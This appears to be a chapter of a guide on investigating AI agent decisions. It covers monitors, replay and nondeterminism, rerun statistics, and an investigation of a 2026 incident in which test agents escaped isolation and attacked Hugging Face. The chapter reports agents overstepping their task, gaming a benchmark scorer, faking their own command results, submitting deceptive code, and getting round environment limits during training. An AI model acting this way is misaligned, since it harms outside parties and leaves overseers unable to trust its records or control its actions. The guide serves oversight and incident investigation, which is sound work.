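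When rules are clear, software can do part of the reviewer's work. Hossain and colleagues' monitor tracks which data went into each file, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. When the software blocked every action that the monitor flagged or could not assess, the share of unsafe actions that got through fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent, with a small loss of legitimate work. Reviewers could then concentrate on the actions the monitor can't assess, but they would still get no warning about the violations it misses.

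Operators can test their reviewers by occasionally inserting a proposal they know to be wrong, with the command disconnected from any real server. Some of these proposals should be persuasive, such as one that treats a live database as a test database because its name ends in "test", when the connection log showing otherwise is easy to overlook. If reviewers approve 5 of 20 wrong proposals, the operator should assume they also approve a substantial share of the agent's real mistakes, and should not rely on their approval alone for irreversible actions.

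## Reconstructing a past decision

Some wrong actions will get past every reviewer, and someone then has to work out what the system believed when it acted. An investigator can reconstruct a past decision in four ways.

| Procedure | What it needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record | The saved inputs, outputs and any intermediate values | What the system received, wrote and did |
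| Recompute the activations | The exact tokens, the model's weights and matching software | What the model computed while it processed that text |
| Sample the decision again | The exact context and settings, and a working copy of the same model | How often the system acts this way in that situation |
| Sample it with one input changed | The same, plus a realistic edit | Whether the action depends on that input |

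People use "replay" for any of the last three, which causes confusion. Recomputing activations uses only the recorded text, whereas sampling the decision again generates new text, which may lead to a different action.

Recomputing also gives the probability the model assigned to each word it wrote, but these probabilities are easy to misread. Suppose the database agent wrote "this is a test copy, so I will delete it" and then issued the command. The command may have had a probability of 0.99 given that sentence, but the investigator can't infer from this how likely the model was to write the sentence.

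Sampling from several points in the text can help reconstruct a past decision. In an invented case, a coding agent overwrites a customer's file. It overwrites the file in 12 of 30 runs restarted from the beginning of its reasoning, 13 of 30 restarted just before the sentence "nobody has edited this since March", and 29 of 30 restarted just after that sentence. The agent was therefore still undecided until it wrote the sentence, since otherwise nearly all the runs restarted just before it would also have overwritten the file.

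### Why the same input gives different outputs

Since word choices are partly random, a model that gives "delete" a probability of 0.6 and "check" 0.4 will pick "check" in about four runs out of ten. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software take the most likely token every time, but with most hosted models some runs still differ because of rounding.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Take a machine that keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

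(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first line, the machine rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice. In the second, it adds the two small numbers first, and their sum is large enough to round the total up. Real chips keep more digits, but running a language model involves so many additions that small differences still appear. If two tokens have almost equal scores, such a difference can reverse their ranking, and the model then continues from a different word.

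In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Willison (2025) writes that he and many others had blamed inconsistent results on chips that run calculations in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published a different explanation. A server processes many customers' requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects how the software carries out the sums. Sarmah quotes the company's conclusion that nearly all language model services give inconsistent results mainly because load, and therefore batch size, varies. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at the time.

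Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. Many of those outputs may mean the same thing, so an investigator should count different actions rather than different texts.

Thinking Machines also released code that does the arithmetic the same way for any batch size. According to Willison, the release includes a demonstration where the small open model Qwen3-8B gives the same output every time. Morph, which sells a code-editing service, reported in March 2026 that all runs match with this method and that it adds about 34% overhead. That figure comes from one vendor, and the overhead probably depends on the model and the hardware.

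An operator who wants exact replay has to use the method, and accept its overhead, when the agent makes the original decision. If the operator turns it on only afterwards, the reruns will match each other but may not match the original. Exact replay also doesn't show how typical the decision was. If an agent deletes a database in 2% of runs, an exact repeat of one of those runs will delete it every time. To estimate the rate, the investigator has to let the random choices vary across reruns.

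Tools can also make a rerun differ from the original run. If the database agent retrieves the connection log again in June, it gets June's connections. The investigator can have the software return the recorded results instead, but this works only until the agent runs a command it didn't run the first time. The investigator then needs a copy of the server as it was during the original run, or has to stop the rerun there and count it separately. A disconnected copy may also look like a test to the model, which may then act more carefully than it did on the real server.

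Sampling becomes impossible once the provider retires the model, because reruns on a newer version are evidence about that version only.

### What 30 reruns can show

Suppose an investigator runs the database agent 30 times on the original context and it never deletes anything. The true rate of deletion could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no deletions in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for 30 runs falls to 5% when p is 0.095. The 30 runs are therefore not enough to conclude that the record is wrong or that something outside the model caused the deletion.

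| Reruns without a deletion | Highest true rate still allowed, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If no run produces a deletion, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a rough 95% upper limit on the deletion rate. With a true rate of 2%, the investigator would see no deletions in 30 runs more than half the time. Even a 1% rate matters to a company whose agents face similar choices 1,000 times a day, since it would mean about ten deletions daily. People also investigate decisions because they went wrong, so the one under investigation is more likely than most to have been rare.

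The rate of a frequent result is uncertain too. If the agent deletes the database in 28 of 30 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 99%, which is still high enough to call the deletion typical.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a piece of data called the *flag*. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examine its records for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised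 message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so the investigators could not run it again and had to use the records alone to work out what most of the agents had believed.

| Evidence | What it contained | Known gaps |
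|---|---|---|
| Copy of the message board | 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files | Agents also communicated in other places |
| About 1,300 transcripts | Each agent's actions and its full written reasoning | No times for individual actions; some activity missing; some command results faked |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | How OpenAI had assembled the data, and their impressions of the agents | The researchers worked for the company under investigation |

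The investigators nearly had to rely on a much less complete record. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, the investigators picked messages at random and looked for transcripts from the agents that had written them. Most were missing, and OpenAI estimated from a larger check that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the message board, which produced most of the final set.

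When the investigators repeated the test on 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that wrote each one and found the likely author of nearly all the others. The counts add up to 99 messages in the report's text and 101 in its table, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

They learned from the fuller record that "PHASEONE" in the messages was an agent's name, not a stage of some project as they had thought. They also discovered that some agents had faked the results of their own commands. At least 96 transcripts contained such fakes, all of them small and obvious tests. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST".

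OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts OpenAI saw to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the fakes Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, unless the graders and monitors use different logs. An investigator should therefore compare an agent's transcript with records the agent could not alter, such as those of the server that received its commands.

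The investigators also had to rebuild the timeline. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test these estimates, they hid the known times one by one and tried to predict them. Half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours, in a stretch with few known times. The timeline was reliable enough to show which day an agent joined the attack, but not always which of two agents acted first.

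### What the agents believed about the scoring

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks, but they kept working for days because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not obtained the flag in the intended way. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

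Several kinds of evidence support this account of what the agents believed. The agents stated the belief in their reasoning and in messages to one another. They also acted on it by warning newcomers not to look at the calculated flag, in case the scorer found it in their transcripts. The investigators traced the belief to the published paper on ExploitGym, which the agents had read. Because all of this evidence fits together, the belief very likely influenced what the agents did.

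Some agents recorded their beliefs as numbers. One had planned an experiment that might reveal how the scorer worked but could also spoil its own result. It wrote that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and carried a risk of perhaps more than 20%, then called it off. Such figures may not be well calibrated, but an investigator can use them to compare the decision with the agent's stated reasons.

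The agents were right about some things. Many concluded that their task was impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

### Why they attacked Hugging Face

In a check of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and found none that concluded it was allowed. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Early accounts of the motive relied on less evidence. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test, but the transcripts contradict its suggestion that they might not have considered this cheating.

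The first part is still in dispute. OpenAI's August report describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They point out that many agents were already confident their tasks had no legitimate solution. These agents also had the flags, but still needed a way to make a flag look honestly earned.

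The investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label each agent's motives. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

These labels are weak evidence on their own. The investigators did not have time to inspect them carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's transcript to learn about the scorer. The 100 agents also joined after the attack had started, and those that began it may have had other reasons. What the agents already had is stronger evidence, and it makes METR's account more likely for most of them, though a substantial minority may still have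 wanted answers.

An investigator could better distinguish between the accounts by giving some agents the scorer's code and others a set of solutions, then seeing which group stopped pursuing Hugging Face. This experiment would require the research model, or at least reruns with GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered only a small share of the agents.

The difference matters for prevention. Hiding the answers would help if the agents wanted them. OpenAI could have corrected any misunderstanding of the scoring, but many agents would then probably have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks for cheating. The attack might not have happened, but OpenAI would have been less likely to notice the cheating.

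### The investigators' doubts

Wijk and colleagues were most concerned about their dependence on AI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and made up differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Because the same model had taken part in the attack, the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately, though they saw no instance of this.

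OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. They write that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

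Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process probably ended them but don't know why. The later drop in activity is therefore weak evidence that the agents lost interest or had second thoughts.

Their investigation did not cover how the agents came to behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. OpenAI examined this itself by searching the reasoning from earlier training. It found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of their environment, and that this became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model.

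OpenAI also ran an experiment with changed inputs and reports that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task when they had the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which mattered. OpenAI calls the result preliminary and doesn't name the models it tested.

### Hindsight

On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. According to OpenAI, staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

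Anyone who knows what happened in July will find this advice hard to understand. To judge it fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts the staff received that month and how many turned out to be harmless. OpenAI doesn't report either number. But the criticism rests only partly on hindsight, because the staff had already identified the message board. OpenAI adds that the leaders responsible for incidents were still unaware of it in early July.

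The same distortion affects judgements about an agent. Once a reviewer knows that the database was live, the recent connection looks like an obvious warning, but in the agent's context it was one line among 10,000 tokens. To reduce this effect, an investigator can cut the record off just before the action and show it to people who don't know the outcome, along with records of similar decisions that turned out well. If they approve the deletion as often as the harmless actions, the warning was less obvious than it now seems.

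Claims about what would have prevented an incident need similar care. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying the incident, so the incident is not an independent test of it. Uber's replay of the Tempe crash with newer software had the same weakness.

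### The system's own later explanation

An agent that explains itself after an accident, as the PocketOS agent did, can come up with a reason that fits the outcome. If the database agent learns that the data were live, it may say "I ignored the recent connection", even if it considered the connection and took it for an automatic check.

An agent may also lack the information to answer. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents lost recent memory when their environment reset, but their messages stayed on the board. One later found messages it had written but could not remember sending. If an investigator had asked whether it had sent them, it could have sincerely said no.

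A different copy of the model is not necessarily more reliable. One agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. When GPT-5.6 Sol summarised this for Wijk and colleagues, it did not make clear that the act was deceptive. When a second copy was asked to review the first one's work, it suggested that the summary may have been too harsh, since other agents on the board had approved the act.

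An investigator who wants the agent's account should ask a copy that has only the original context, and doesn't know the outcome, why it made the decision, and should ask several times. The answers are still only hypotheses to test. The reasoning the agent wrote before it acted is better evidence because the outcome can't have influenced it, though it may leave out the belief that mattered.

### An order of work

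1. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the records before anyone repairs the system, and keep the exact model version in a form that investigators can run in isolation. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the service that held it, so the investigators could not exclude late changes. Locking the research model away was a sensible precaution, but it also prevented reruns.

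2. **Build the timeline.** For each fact, note when it became true and when the system received it. Mark the gaps, and note how accurate each time is.

3. **List rival accounts of what the system believed.** Write down what each one predicts before running any tests, so that the results can't shape the predictions. The table below does this for the database agent.

4. **Test the accounts.** Begin with the record, which can rule some out at no cost, and then choose the reruns on which the remaining accounts disagree. Include an edit that should make no difference.

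5. **State a confidence for each claim.** Separate what the agent received, what it believed and why it acted, because the evidence for these is rarely equally strong.

| Possible account | What the record should contain | What reruns should show |
|---|---|---|
| It never received the connection log | No log in the saved context | Fewer deletions when the log is added |
| It believed the database was an unused test copy | Nothing that treats the data as needed | Fewer deletions when the context states that the database is live |
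| It knew the database was live but thought the operator wanted it gone | Perhaps reasoning about the instruction to free space | As many deletions when the context states that the database is live |
| It misread the time of the connection | Perhaps a wrong date in its reasoning | Fewer deletions when the log gives the time more clearly |

Suppose the saved context contains the log, which rules out the first account. The agent deletes the database in 28 of 30 reruns, in 27 when the log gives the time more clearly, and in 2 when the context states that the database is live. The investigator could then report:

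- The agent received the connection log. This is almost certain, because the software saved the context after its last cut.
- It probably believed that the database was an unused test copy, because it almost always stopped when told otherwise.
- It probably did not misread the time, though 30 runs could miss a small effect.
- Why it gave the connection so little weight is unknown. It may have taken the connection for an automatic check, which the investigator could test by adding the name of the program that connected.
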